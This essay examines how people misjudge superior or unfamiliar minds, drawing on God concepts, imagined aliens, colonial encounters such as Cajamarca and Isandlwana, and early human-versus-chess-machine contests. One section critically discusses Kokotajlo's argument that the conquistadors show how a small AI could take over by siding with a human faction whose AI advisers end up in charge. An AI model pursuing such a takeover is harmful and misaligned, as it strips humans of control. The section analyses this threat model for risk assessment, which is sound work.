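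The researchers compared this to a compass that always points the way its owner is facing. According to the University of Chicago, they also accepted that God's presumed views might guide people who are unsure of their own. Almost all the participants were American Christians, so it was unclear whether the findings would apply to anyone else.

Later studies support the main finding but also show its limits. Ross, Lelkes and Russell (2012), in *How Christians Reconcile Their Personal Political Views*, asked American Christians what Jesus would think about current political issues. Conservatives' and liberals' answers differed almost as much as their own views did. But conservatives placed Jesus to their left on taxing people to reduce inequality and on the treatment of immigrants, and liberals placed him to their right on abortion and gay marriage.

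In *Thinking from God's perspective decreases biased valuation* (2016), Jeremy Ginges and colleagues found a larger gap between believers' own views and those they attributed to God. They asked 555 young Palestinian Muslims whether a man should be killed to save five children, who were Palestinian in some versions and Jewish Israeli in others. Many participants were more willing to save the Palestinian children, but fewer made this distinction when they answered as they thought Allah would. SPSP's *Religious believers think God values the lives of out-group members* describes later experiments that found the same tendency in several religious groups. For *Thinking about God discourages dehumanization of religious outgroups* (2022), Smith, Pasek and colleagues ran seven studies with a total of 2,323 American Christians and Israeli Jews. Participants thought God would see members of other religious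 groups as more fully human than the participants themselves did.

These findings don't contradict Epley's, because the researchers measured different things. Suppose three people rate their support for a policy at 2, 4 and 6 out of 7, and think God would rate it at 3, 5 and 7. Their own ratings predict God's perfectly, even though each of them thinks God supports the policy slightly more than they do. Believers may well start from their own opinion and move it towards what they think a better person would believe, which would give them a God who is more generous than they are but whose views still depend on their own.

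### Life on other planets before the telescope could settle it

People seem to imagine animals in much the same way. In the early 1990s the psychologist Thomas Ward asked students to draw creatures from a planet very different from Earth. Most of the creatures had eyes, legs and two matching sides. When Ward told students that a creature had feathers, they were more likely to give it wings and a beak. Barrett and Keil suggest that people might imagine God similarly, by choosing the nearest familiar kind of thing and changing a few features.

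The Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens did this on a much larger scale in *Cosmotheoros*, published posthumously in 1698. Copernicus had shown that the Earth was one planet among several, and Huygens saw no reason why it should be the only one with living things. He compared this inference to how someone who has seen a dog dissected can expect to find similar organs in an ox.

Huygens then reasoned that the inhabitants would need eyes, instruments and mathematics to study the stars, which he thought any rational creature would want to do. To make instruments they would need hands or something equally useful, and he couldn't think of an alternative. He gave them writing, houses, ships and music, and argued that musical harmony must be the same everywhere because it rests on fixed proportions. He also thought that justice on Jupiter couldn't be very different from justice in Holland. He called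 it ridiculous to suppose that a rational mind could live only in a body shaped like ours, yet he described beings whose society closely resembled his own.

Some of this may be right, since a civilisation elsewhere might well discover the same geometry. But Huygens based each step on humans, the only technological species he knew, and he had no way of telling which human features any such species must have and which were accidental.

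Huygens mostly treated the other planets' inhabitants as our equals. Immanuel Kant ranked them in his *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens* (1755). Newton had calculated that Jupiter and Saturn are less dense than the Earth. Kant reasoned that bodies farther from the Sun consist of lighter, finer matter, and that coarse matter slows down thought. He concluded that thinking beings become more perfect with distance from the Sun, with humans somewhere in the middle. He also argued that Jupiter's inhabitants must be quicker than humans, because a day there lasts only about ten hours and beings as slow as us could do very little before dark.

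Kant thought that the inhabitants of planets farther from the sun had better minds. He regarded this rule as close to certain, although he had never observed an inhabitant of another planet. He thought the people Europeans of his time considered least advanced would pass for Newtons on Mercury or Venus, while on Saturn Newton would pass for an ape, a comparison he took from a poem by Alexander Pope. His ranking of the planets extended one that his readers already applied to people on Earth. His Saturnians surpassed humans in the qualities he admired in humans, especially quick understanding and control over the passions.

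### The Martian canal builders

In 1877 the Italian astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli drew a map of Mars covered in straight lines. He called them *canali*, which can mean natural channels, but many English-speaking readers understood "canals". The Library of Congress notes that other astronomers couldn't produce such precise-looking maps, and that without photographs the precision gave his map authority. In 1886 several other observers reported seeing the lines.

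Percival Lowell, a wealthy American, built an observatory at Flagstaff, Arizona, largely to study the supposed canals on Mars. Between May 1894 and April 1895 he and his assistants made 917 drawings of the planet. The Public Domain Review's *martian canal maps* summarises his theory that the lines were irrigation channels, built by an advanced civilisation to bring water from the polar caps as the seasons changed. Lowell thought that Mars was drying out and that only a planet-wide system could keep its inhabitants alive. He also thought the lines were too straight, and met too neatly at round dark spots he called oases, to be natural.

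Lowell warned that Martian beings would not be Martian men, but he judged them as one might judge a city government. He wrote that a more comprehensive mind than the one in charge of our own public works was behind the canals, and that "party politics, at all events, have had no part in them". He calculated that a Martian could be much larger than a human and could dig far more, because gravity on Mars is weaker. The Suez Canal had opened in 1869 and a French company had recently gone bankrupt trying to dig one through Panama, so Lowell was crediting the Martians with success at one of the most impressive kinds of engineering his contemporaries attempted.

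Lowell's critics disputed both that the lines existed and that, if they did, someone must have built them.

In 1903 the astronomer Walter Maunder and his colleague J. E. Evans published a test of the first. *Experiments as to the Actuality of the "Canals" observed on Mars* describes 13 experiments with boys from the Royal Hospital School in Greenwich, most of them aged 12 to 14, who knew nothing about the debate. The boys sat at different distances from a disc a few inches wide and copied what was on it. They were told to draw everything they could see but nothing they were unsure of.

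Most of the discs had markings but no canals. The one that produced the clearest results was based on a drawing by Schiaparelli, with his canals left out and small irregular marks and winding, river-like lines added. Boys who sat close enough saw these marks more or less as they were, boys farther back saw them merge into straight lines, and boys at the back mostly saw nothing. Over four experiments with this disc, boys 15 feet away drew an average of 2 canals each, boys about 25 feet away drew 5, and boys about 37 feet away drew 1.3. Some of the lines matched named canals on the maps of Mars. Three boys agreed on one that Schiaparelli had never reported, and Evans and Maunder named it "Allen's Canal" after one of the boys.

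The boys who copied the main features most accurately also tended to draw the most canals, and practice made boys more likely to see them, so carelessness doesn't explain the canals. In one experiment the disc showed only the outlines of the dark regions, and none of the 19 boys drew a canal.

In another experiment the disc had canals on it, and 10 of the 11 boys drew them without hesitation, even from the back. Evans and Maunder considered this especially important. The eye can detect a long line much narrower than the smallest dot it can see, so they argued that if Mars had a real network of lines like those on the maps, every observer would see it and there would be no controversy.

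The experiments showed that honest, sharp-eyed observers could see canals that weren't there, but not that this had happened at Flagstaff. Lowell dismissed the idea as the "small boy theory". The French astronomer Camille Flammarion, who was sympathetic to the canals, reportedly repeated the test with French schoolboys, and they drew no canals. A disc in a classroom also doesn't shimmer as a planet does when seen through the Earth's atmosphere. But Lowell now had to explain why other good observers with large telescopes couldn't see the lines. His answer, that only Flagstaff had good enough air, was hard for anyone elsewhere to check.

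The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, co-discoverer of natural selection, disputed the second point in *Is Mars Habitable?* (1907). Lowell had put the average temperature on Mars at 48°F (9°C). Wallace correctly argued from estimates by the physicist John Poynting that it was far below freezing, and the actual figure is around −60°C. He also argued that the thin polar caps held too little water to irrigate a planet, and that any water sent through thousands of miles of open channels under a cloudless sky would evaporate or soak away long before it arrived. He wrote that beings who tried it would be "madmen rather than intelligent", and concluded that Mars was uninhabitable.

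Wallace's case was strong because most of it depended on heat and water, which behave the same way for any engineer, however clever. If it had depended on his being unable to think of a motive for building canals, it would have been much weaker evidence against a mind superior to his own. But he accepted that the lines were real, and explained them as cracks in the cooling surface. He also had a theory to protect. In *Man's Place in the Universe* (1903), he had argued that the Earth was near the centre of the stars and was probably the only inhabited world, and that the purpose of the universe was to produce human beings. That gave him a poor reason to dislike the idea of superior Martians, but his physical reasons for thinking there weren't any were still excellent.

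In July 1965 the American spacecraft Mariner 4 flew past Mars and sent back 21 complete pictures and part of another. They showed a cratered surface like the Moon's, with no canals. The atmospheric pressure turned out to be less than 1% of Earth's, too low for open canals. The pictures covered only about 1% of the planet, so a believer could still have hoped for canals elsewhere. Mariner 9 photographed almost all of Mars from orbit in 1971 and 1972. When Carl Sagan and Paul Fox compared its pictures with the old maps, they found that most of the canals didn't correspond to anything on the surface.

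### People, only more so

In all these cases, people imagined the superior being as much like a human, but with more of the abilities that they valued or that the situation called for. Huygens' planet-dwellers are astronomers, as he was. Kant's Saturnians are better philosophers than any on Earth, and Lowell's Martians run better public works than his home city of Boston did. The students' God hears prayers from across the world but deals with them one at a time.

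Most people who pictured gods or aliens as humanlike would have denied doing so. Huygens and Lowell both warned against assuming a human shape, and almost all of the students said that God could do many things at once. The warnings were sincere and correct, but they had little effect on the details that followed. Saying that aliens won't be like us rules out almost nothing. An author still has to decide what they eat, want and build, and humans are the only example to copy from.

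It isn't unreasonable to imagine other minds by starting from human ones, but doing so can lead to different kinds of error. The students underestimated a being they had described as unlimited, while Lowell credited Mars with intelligent inhabitants when it had none. Both considered too narrow a range of possibilities.

The cases are also famous, and people may remember Lowell because his Martians were so recognisable. Some writers have done better at imagining minds unlike ours. In Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* (1961), scientists spend generations studying a planet-wide ocean that appears to think, and never find out what it wants or whether it has noticed them. Kant, too, eventually imagined a difference in kind rather than degree. In his *Anthropology* (1798), he considered rational beings on another planet who could think only aloud, so that everyone nearby would hear their every thought.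 Unless they were all as pure as angels, he wrote, it was hard to see how they could live together in peace.

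## Encounters between societies of unequal technology

When strangers with better weapons landed on a coast, the people who lived there could observe them and send someone to count them. Historians can sometimes compare what those people concluded with what the strangers then did. Nobody could check Huygens's and Kant's descriptions of the inhabitants of other planets in this way.

In each of these encounters, the stronger side had better weapons and ships, more resistance to certain diseases, more information about its opponents or more allies, but it was not more intelligent. *Burying the White Gods* (Townsend, 2003) uses an argument from the biologist Jared Diamond to attribute the technology gap between Spain and Mexico to differences in the plants available to early farmers, not in intelligence. Farming leads to larger populations and faster invention, but people only take it up full-time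 where the local wild plants make it worth the risk. The Fertile Crescent had protein-rich wheat and peas. Mexico had teosinte, a nearly useless plant that took millennia of part-time cultivation to become maize. Mexicans therefore took up full-time farming later, and in 1519 they had no steel or ocean-going ships.

### Cajamarca, November 1532

In 1532 Atahualpa had just defeated his half-brother Huáscar in a civil war for the Inca throne. The war followed the death of their father in an epidemic, possibly of smallpox that had spread from the Spanish settlements ahead of the Spaniards. Atahualpa was resting near the highland town of Cajamarca with an army of at least 40,000 while Francisco Pizarro marched towards him with 168 men, 62 of them on horseback.

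Atahualpa knew a good deal about the Spaniards, including that they were few and mortal. A chief near the coast had reported that the strangers put local rulers in chains, and claimed to have killed three of them and a horse. An Inca noble had visited Pizarro's camp. According to Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), he told Atahualpa that these were not fighting men and that he could tie them all up with 200 Indians. But as far as anyone can tell, Atahualpa had never heard of Mexico, where, as Pizarro knew, Hernán Cortés had taken the Aztec ruler captive and destroyed his capital eleven years before.

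On 15 November Pizarro occupied the town and sent horsemen to invite Atahualpa to meet him there. One of them, Hernando de Soto, rode so close that the horse's breath stirred the fringe on Atahualpa's forehead. Atahualpa didn't move, and he agreed to come the next day.

Atahualpa set out late, stopped outside the town and seemed ready to camp for the night, but went on when Pizarro urged him by message to come. He left his army on the plain and entered the main square on a litter with some 5,000 or 6,000 attendants, who had either no weapons or small ones under their clothes. The square was empty. In Spanish accounts, one of his men told him that the strangers were hiding because they were afraid. Pizarro's young cousin Pedro later confirmed that they were afraid, writing that many of the Spaniards waiting in the buildings wet themselves from terror without noticing.

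A friar came out with an interpreter and told Atahualpa to accept Christianity. Atahualpa looked at the friar's prayer book and threw it on the ground. Pizarro gave the signal, his men fired their few small cannon, and the horsemen charged out of the buildings around the square. The exits were narrow, and people were crushed against them until part of a wall gave way. In about two hours the Spaniards killed between 2,000 and 7,000 people without losing a man. Pizarro dragged Atahualpa off his litter alive, and the army outside withdrew without attacking.

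Atahualpa then offered a room full of gold, and twice as much silver, for his freedom. He seems to have assumed that the Spaniards would take the treasure and leave, or at least that he was gaining time. While he was captive, his subjects still obeyed him, and he had Huáscar killed. The Spaniards collected the ransom, melted it down, and executed Atahualpa in July 1533.

Atahualpa had the numbers right, but he misjudged how much damage horsemen with steel weapons could do to a crowd in an enclosed square, and whether so few men would dare to try. Neither mistake was foolish, because nothing in his experience suggested that 168 Spaniards would attack a ruler within reach of an army more than 200 times as large. The Spaniards reported that he had meant to capture them himself, keep the horses for breeding, sacrifice some of the men and castrate the others. But almost everything known about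 his reasoning comes from the men who robbed and killed him, and they had reason to claim that he had planned to betray them first.

### Whether the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods

The best-known story about the conquest of Mexico involves the opposite error. The Aztecs supposedly mistook Cortés for the god Quetzalcoatl, who had promised to return from the east that year, and were too awestruck to resist until it was too late.

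Townsend found little evidence that anyone in Mexico seriously believed at the time that Cortés was Quetzalcoatl, and no good evidence that the prophecy of the god's return existed before the conquest. Cortés never wrote in his letters that anybody took him for a god. His former chaplain, Francisco López de Gómara, who had never been to the Americas, made the claim in print in 1552. The full Quetzalcoatl story first appears in the Florentine Codex, which the Franciscan friar Bernardo de Sahagún and his Aztec students compiled a generation after the conquest. According to the codex, people also took an earlier captain for Quetzalcoatl in 1518, which undermines the claim that Cortés happened to arrive in the prophesied year. Cholula, the only city in the empire where Quetzalcoatl was a leading god, was also the only one to mount a concerted attack on Cortés on his way to the capital.

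The Aztecs called the Spaniards *teotl*, a word that later dictionaries translate as "god" but that also covered capricious spirits and the people who impersonated them in ceremonies. The conquistador Bernal Díaz tells how Cortés exploited this by sending some local allies an old musketeer with a scarred face, one blind eye and a limp, who fired his gun in the air as he walked through the forest. The joke only works if a *teotl* could be something like a frightening sorcerer. The Aztecs also had few other words for the Spaniards, because they identified people by their city or social role, and the Spaniards had neither.

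The story probably lasted so long because it suited people who had no wish to flatter Cortés as well as the conquerors themselves. The conquerors enjoyed the flattery, and some complained when priests told the locals to call them Christians rather than gods. Sahagún's students were the sons and grandsons of Aztec priests and nobles, whose job had included foreseeing disasters. If there had been omens and prophecies, then their families had known what was coming and been paralysed by it, which was less embarrassing than having had no idea. Modern writers who sympathised with the Aztecs could use the story to explain the defeat without calling anyone less capable.

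The Aztecs' response to the Spaniards looks like military intelligence work. Moctezuma, their ruler, had the coast watched from 1517. When Cortés landed, Moctezuma sent painters to record the numbers of men, horses and boats, and relays of messengers then reported every stage of the march. During the war the Aztecs made extra-long spears to use against horsemen and learned to zigzag their canoes so that gunners couldn't aim at them. They captured a cannon, realised that they had no powder or training to fire it, and sank it in the lake. When the Spaniards built a catapult that threw its stone almost straight up, the Aztec account dwelt on how the Spaniards stood around arguing and jabbing their fingers at one another.

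Townsend also suggests that Moctezuma let the Spaniards into his capital because he feared the political consequences of fighting them outside it. He had learned that they won battles in open country, and heavy losses would have shown his subject cities that he was weak, so they might have rebelled. This is an inference from his actions, since no Aztec document survives from the 1520s or 1530s, but it fits those actions much better than awe does.

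The Aztecs' worst disadvantage may have been how little they knew about the Spanish. In the summer of 1520, a year before the Aztec capital fell, the artist Albrecht Dürer admired Aztec goldwork at an exhibition in Brussels, while the Aztecs still had no settled name for the people they were fighting.

### Captain Cook and the god Lono

A similar story about Hawaii has better evidence. When Captain James Cook anchored in Kealakekua Bay in January 1779, priests led him to a temple, wrapped him in red cloth and called him Lono, the name of a god whose festival was going on. He left in early February, came back a week later with a broken mast, and quarrelled with the islanders over thefts. When someone stole one of his boats, he tried to take the king hostage, and a crowd killed him.

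The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that the Hawaiians received Cook as a form of the god Lono. Cook happened to sail round the island in the same direction as Lono's annual procession, and his masts and sails resembled the god's image, a tall crosspiece hung with white cloth. When Cook came back out of season, he upset the ritual order in which the king took over from the god, and Sahlins thought this helped explain why the Hawaiians killed him.

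In *The Apotheosis of Captain Cook* (1992), the Sri Lankan anthropologist Gananath Obeyesekere attacked Marshall Sahlins's claim that the Hawaiians had received Cook as the god Lono. He thought that they had made Cook an honorary chief and given him the name Lono, which other people also bore, because they wanted a well-armed ally in their war with the island of Maui. He argued that Europeans had invented Cook's status as a god, following a long tradition of tales about explorers worshipped by natives. Sahlins replied in *How "Natives" Think* (1995) that Obeyesekere was crediting the Hawaiians with a European's idea of common sense and ignoring what they thought. The Hawaiian word *akua*, which missionaries translated as "god", had a much broader meaning than the Christian God and included beings that people could bargain with or defeat.

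Sahlins is probably right that Hawaiians linked Cook with Lono. One of Cook's officers, James King, wrote at the time that the ceremonies seemed close to adoration, and islanders later asked the British when Lono would return. But some of the fullest Hawaiian accounts come from the mission schools of the 1830s, and the missionaries liked the story because they held that God had punished Cook for letting people worship him. The Hawaiians killed Cook within hours after he threatened their king. Whatever they meant by calling him Lono, it didn't make them think that he was invulnerable or that they had to obey him.

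### The emperor's letter to George III

In 1793 Lord Macartney led a British embassy to China with a shipload of scientific instruments and manufactured gifts. The Qianlong emperor wrote to George III that he "set no value on objects strange or ingenious" and had no use for British manufactures. Because Britain defeated China in the Opium War less than fifty years later, the letter became a standard example of a ruler too arrogant to notice a superior power. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1922 that "no one understands China until this document has ceased to seem absurd".

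Harrison (2017), in *The Qianlong Emperor’s Letter to George III*, compared the letter's famous sentence with more than 600 Chinese documents on the embassy that an archive in Beijing published in 1996. In the letter, the emperor mainly refused Macartney's demands for a permanent ambassador in Beijing, more ports, lower taxes, an island off the coast and some territory near Guangzhou. Around the same time, he warned the governors of the coastal provinces that "England is stronger and fiercer than the other countries in the Western Ocean". He told them to strengthen their defences and keep the British off the islands. He also ordered the customs officials in Guangzhou to stop their clerks extorting money and not to raise duties even slightly, so that the British would have no excuse for a fight. He hardly mentioned the kowtow, the ceremonial bow that most later accounts treat as the cause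 of the quarrel. The British had worried about it, and a London cartoonist mocked the scene before the embassy sailed.

The letter attracted little notice until a bestselling English history of the Qing court printed it in 1914, after a revolution had overthrown the dynasty. In the 1920s, nationalist Chinese scholars who wanted to show why the old regime had failed began to publish the palace archives. They hadn't yet opened the part that held the most useful military papers. They chose 47 documents on the embassy, including three of the eight about the kowtow, and ended with the emperor's letter. They left out his order to the governors, although they had it. The American historian John Fairbank relied on such collections, and his 1954 textbook with Teng Ssu-yü brought a shortened version of the letter to generations of students.

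As with the Aztecs, the story was useful to several groups. British writers could treat the war as the answer to an insult, and Chinese revolutionaries could blame the dynasty. Harrison's evidence shows that the emperor didn't ignore the threat, but not that he fully understood it, and she accepts that his court knew very little about the details of British expansion. It is possible to judge a rival's present strength fairly well without any idea of how fast it is growing. The emperor's precautions were reasonable against the Britain of 1793 but inadequate by 1841, when the British brought an iron steamship that could tow warships up Chinese rivers against wind and current.

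### Isandlwana and Adwa

Better-armed invaders have also misjudged the people they were invading. In January 1879 Lord Chelmsford led a British army into the Zulu kingdom. He had recently fought the Xhosa, who mostly avoided pitched battles, and his main worry was that the Zulus would do the same. He had written that the Zulus' first experience of his soldiers' new rifles would surprise them so much that they would not be formidable afterwards. When he camped under a hill called Isandlwana, he didn't dig trenches or put the wagons in a defensive ring, although his own instructions and Boers who had fought the Zulus had recommended it.

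Before dawn on 22 January, Chelmsford took more than half of his men to look for the Zulu army, which was in a valley only a few miles away on the other side of the camp. About 20,000 Zulus, mostly carrying spears and shields, attacked the roughly 1,800 people he had left behind. They killed over 1,300 of them and lost at least 1,000 of their own. That night, about 150 men with the same rifles held a mission station at nearby Rorke's Drift against several thousand Zulus, firing from behind walls of grain sacks and biscuit boxes. Chelmsford had been right that the rifles were deadly, but he overlooked how much that depended on how his men were positioned.

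The Italian defeat at Adwa in northern Ethiopia had other causes. General Oreste Baratieri had about 17,000 men, many of them Eritrean, and Emperor Menelik II had around 100,000. Both armies were short of food, and Baratieri was inclined to retreat. But the Italian prime minister had mocked his lack of progress in a telegram, his brigade commanders wanted to fight, and spies reported that many of Menelik's soldiers had left to forage. Baratieri decided to occupy high ground overnight, assuming that Menelik would either attack him there at a disadvantage or withdraw.

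On 1 March 1896 one of Baratieri's brigades, following a bad map, marched miles too far ahead. The Ethiopians surrounded it and then beat the others separately. About 6,000 of Baratieri's men died. Most of Menelik's soldiers had modern firearms, some of which Italy had supplied when it hoped to make him a client. Many Italians still pictured a colonial war against spearmen, although that picture of Ethiopia had been out of date for years.

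The table compares these battles with Cajamarca and with Omdurman, where a British and Egyptian army with machine guns fought the Mahdist state in Sudan in 1898. The numbers are approximate.

| Battle | Invading side | Defending side | Result for the invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cajamarca, 1532 | 168 | 6,000 in the square, 40,000 or more outside | Won, no deaths |
| Isandlwana, 1879 | 1,800 | 20,000 | Lost, over 1,300 deaths |
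| Rorke's Drift, 1879 | 150 | 3,000 to 4,000 | Held out, 17 deaths |
| Adwa, 1896 | 17,000 | 100,000 | Lost, about 6,000 deaths |
| Omdurman, 1898 | 25,000 | 50,000 | Won, about 50 deaths |

The invaders were outnumbered in every battle, most heavily in two that they didn't lose. Victories like Omdurman were far more common than defeats like Isandlwana, which people remember partly because it was so unusual. A nineteenth-century officer who always expected the better-armed army to win would usually have been right. Both losing generals understood their weapons fairly well but knew too little about the people they were facing.

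### The conquistadors as a precedent for AI

Some writers on AI have used the conquest of the Americas to argue that a fairly modest advantage could be enough for a takeover. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) adds the case of Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized a string of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, and argues that an AI wouldn't need more power than the rest of the world combined. The conquistadors started with a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources, knew little about the places they were invading, and fought among themselves. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him. Their technology was better, but people could still kill a man in armour, and some of Albuquerque's enemies had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo guesses that the rest of their advantage was diplomatic and strategic cunning, which the Spanish and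 Portuguese had gained from earlier conquests and their opponents had no similar experience to draw on.

The military part of this holds up well. The Aztecs couldn't make up for Spanish cavalry and steel by adding more men. After his expulsion from the capital, Cortés fought many battles over several weeks before he recorded the first Spanish death of the new campaign.

The part about cunning is weaker because some of it rests on Cortés's word. Kokotajlo repeats the traditional account, in which Cortés took Moctezuma hostage soon after arriving and ruled the empire through him for months. Townsend doubts this because Cortés had about 500 men in a city of perhaps 250,000, depended on his hosts for food, and told nobody outside Mexico about his supposed triumph. She thinks he seized Moctezuma only in April 1520, when the rival Spaniards landed and he had nothing left to lose. Cortés had a legal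 motive to claim he had done so earlier, since the Spanish king could annex a territory only if it submitted voluntarily or lost a just war. If Moctezuma had already submitted, the later uprising counted as treason.

Townsend and Kokotajlo also disagree about help from home. Kokotajlo says the conquests more or less succeeded without it. But seven ships with men and supplies reached Mexico in mid-1520 and three more early in 1521, and Townsend argues that each arrival helped persuade wavering cities to join the Spaniards. If so, the people of those cities correctly judged that many more Spaniards could follow the original 500 adventurers.

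By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés's final assault on the Aztec capital involved about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, most of whom had their own reasons for hating the Aztecs. The conquest was as much a revolt as an invasion. Kokotajlo accepts this and infers that an AI takeover might look like a war between groups of people, one of which has AI advisers that end up in charge. That seems a better use of the history than imagining humans fighting robots. The outcome of such a war would depend on how many people were willing to join the AI's side, which can't be estimated from the history of sixteenth-century Mexico.

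Smallpox also helped the Spaniards, who had neither planned nor understood it. It reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor. After readers raised the point, Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might need a time of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion hadn't changed. His best evidence is Albuquerque, who succeeded without a plague or a civil war. But Albuquerque was only trying to hold ports, which a fleet can do without conquering the empires behind them.

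Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked the cases. He hadn't heard of Albuquerque on the morning he began writing, predicted that a third example would exist, and found one. That is a point in his favour, but he was looking for a successful conqueror, so his search would not have turned up a failed one. He also says that the conquistadors didn't have many failures to set against their successes, which is doubtful. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, took about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four members of the expedition came out alive. Soto, the horseman at Cajamarca, died on a later expedition through the American South that conquered nothing. Albuquerque failed to take Aden. These failures don't refute Kokotajlo's claim, which is only that a small force *occasionally* succeeds, but they make it harder to say how often.

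In his 2018 essay for The Atlantic, *How the Enlightenment Ends*, Henry Kissinger asked whether human history might go the way of the Incas, faced with a Spanish culture that was incomprehensible and even awe-inspiring to them. A talk about a Go-playing program had alarmed him, and he worried that people would depend on machines whose reasoning they couldn't follow. That may be a sensible worry, but the Inca ruler Atahualpa is a poor illustration of it, because he seems to have thought that he could capture the Spaniards whenever he liked. If his defeat at Cajamarca has a lesson for people facing advanced AI, it is about underrating a small and unfamiliar opponent. His successors learned quickly. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet, rebelled in 1536 and wiped out four columns of reinforcements, and the last Inca stronghold held out until 1572.

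Kokotajlo suggests that intelligence might give an AI the kind of advantage that experience gave the conquistadors. This is plausible, but the historical cases don't show it. People also build AI systems and can test them before giving them any power, whereas Atahualpa had only a few weeks of reports and one short meeting to judge the Spanish by.

### Columbus and the aliens

Scientists and writers on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) have argued about such comparisons for longer. In 2010 Stephen Hawking warned that a visit from aliens might turn out for humans as Columbus's arrival did for Native Americans. The anthropologist Kathryn Denning had heard the comparison many times. Her paper *Ten Thousand Revolutions* (Denning, 2006) observes that SETI scientists tend to rely on single analogies where anthropologists would compare many cultures, and that some writers seem to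 start with a theory of history and pick the events that fit. A later conference paper, *The History of Contact on Earth* (Denning, 2010), asks whether stories of contact provide data or only make a point sound vivid.

Denning also thinks the usual version leaves out what happened next. In a 2010 interview with The Walrus, she called the conquest of the Americas a genocide but pointed out that many indigenous nations are still alive, and that for the survivors contact also meant friendship, intermarriage and a slow merging of societies. Hickman and Boatright (2017), in *Stranger danger*, found this blithe and replied that there are no Guanches or Tasmanians left to dispute it. They are wrong about the Tasmanians, since thousands of Aboriginal Tasmanians are alive today. But they also cite population losses of up to 90% across the Americas, and the survival of some descendants would do little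 to reassure anyone deciding whether to risk similar losses.

Writers also differ in which side of these encounters they identify with, so the same few events can support confidence or dread. *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (Wright and Oman-Reagan, 2017) quotes a well-known 1975 argument that aliens would have colonised the galaxy "as we have explored and colonized the Earth". That "we" includes Columbus but not the people he met. Hawking put humanity in the position of those people, as Kissinger did with the Incas.

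The most serious limitation, which Hickman and Boatright concede, is that they had no data on encounters between two unrelated intelligent species. They sorted past encounters by how closely related the two populations were and whether each had human-level intelligence, and found examples of humans meeting other humans, Neanderthals and giant sloths. A group of historians and scientists who advised NASA, quoted in NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication*, recommended treating all such analogies as rough guides. They also preferred cases in which ideas had passed between cultures to cases in which people had physically met. Medieval scholars, for instance, learned astronomy from Greek authors who had been dead for a thousand years. That is a fair comparison for a radio signal from another star or a program that only answers questions, but it fits less well once a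 program can spend money and give people orders.

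## How players and experts judged machines that beat them at games

Games between people and machines leave much better records than the conquest of Peru did. Someone writes down every move, the score shows who was stronger, and players, experts and bookmakers often make predictions beforehand. Stronger programs can later check the moves and find what a player missed, which sometimes shows exactly on which move the player misjudged the machine.

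### The Mechanical Turk

The first famous chess machine, built in 1769 by the Hungarian nobleman Wolfgang von Kempelen, was a fraud. It was a life-size figure in Turkish dress, seated at a cabinet that seemed to be full of clockwork. A strong player hid inside and beat most opponents. In the 1830s the showman Johann Maelzel was touring the United States with it. Edgar Allan Poe watched it play in Richmond, Virginia, and set out to prove that a person controlled it.

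Some of the evidence in Poe's 1836 essay for the Southern Literary Messenger was good. The Turk's shoulder always stirred about two seconds before its arm moved. If the opponent took back a move during that time, the arm stayed still, even when Maelzel had his back turned. Poe concluded that someone other than Maelzel could see the opponent's board. He also noticed that the exhibitions had once stopped while Maelzel's assistant was ill.

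Poe also argued that the Turk could not be a "pure machine" because it sometimes lost, and a pure machine would always win. He thought that anyone who discovered how to make a machine win one game could extend the same principle until it won every game, and that no inventor would stop before doing so.

Poe was right that the Turk wasn't a machine, but wrong about how real machines would play. The first programs that could play a full game of chess appeared in the 1950s, and chess programs lost to good players for decades. Poe was thinking of devices like Charles Babbage's calculating machine, which went from the data to the answer by fixed steps. In his essay, which batgirl reproduces in *E. A. Poe and the Turk*, he argues that chess is different because no move necessarily follows from the one before. He therefore considered a machine that couldn't play chess at all and one that never lost,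 but not one that played fairly well and made mistakes. Library of America (2018) calls this overconfidence in the invincibility of machines based on logic. Garry Kasparov made a similar mistake in 1997.

### David Levy's bet

In August 1968 John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, lost a game of chess to the Scottish champion David Levy at a party in Edinburgh. He told Levy that a computer could beat him within ten years. Levy, who had easily beaten one of the better-known chess programs a few weeks earlier, offered to bet £500 against it. Their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet. The Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006) records that Levy was earning £895 a year at the time. The AI researcher Seymour Papert later wanted to bet on five years instead of ten, but Levy said that would be unfair to Papert and let him join the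 original bet. By the mid-1970s the total was £1,250.

In 1978 Levy beat Chess 4.7, the strongest program available, by 3½–1½. He knew it was very good at finding short tactical tricks but couldn't calculate far ahead, so he made quiet moves whose purpose would become clear only much later. He overdid this in the first game and nearly lost it. Once he was comfortably ahead in the match, he tried a sharp, risky opening to see what would happen, and lost that game.

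McCarthy and his friends were too optimistic by 11 years, since no program beat Levy in a match until Deep Thought in 1989. Levy's own forecasts were mixed. He won the original bet and another covering the next five years. But in 1973 he had speculated that no program would reach his own standard, International Master, before 2000, and that a computer world champion belonged in science fiction. After the 1978 match he wrote that his opponent was far stronger than he had thought possible when he made the bet. By 1989 he correctly expected to lose 4–0 to Deep Thought.

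Levy judged programs best when he had recently studied them and was looking only a few years ahead. Other experts also had trouble predicting the distant future. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel at a computing conference in 1984 couldn't agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, which happened 13 years later.

### Kasparov and Deep Blue

Kasparov, the world champion, played six games against IBM's Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996. Levy said beforehand that Kasparov could win all six if he wanted to, and that he would stake his life on it. In the first game, Deep Blue gave up a pawn for no obvious return, as a strong human player might have done. Kasparov recalled in *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* that he was stunned, because he had thought no computer would make such a move. He lost the game. He later learned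 that Deep Blue had simply calculated far enough ahead to find that it would win the pawn back six moves later. This reassured him, and he won the match 4–2. According to Time, he concluded that he had "a few years left".

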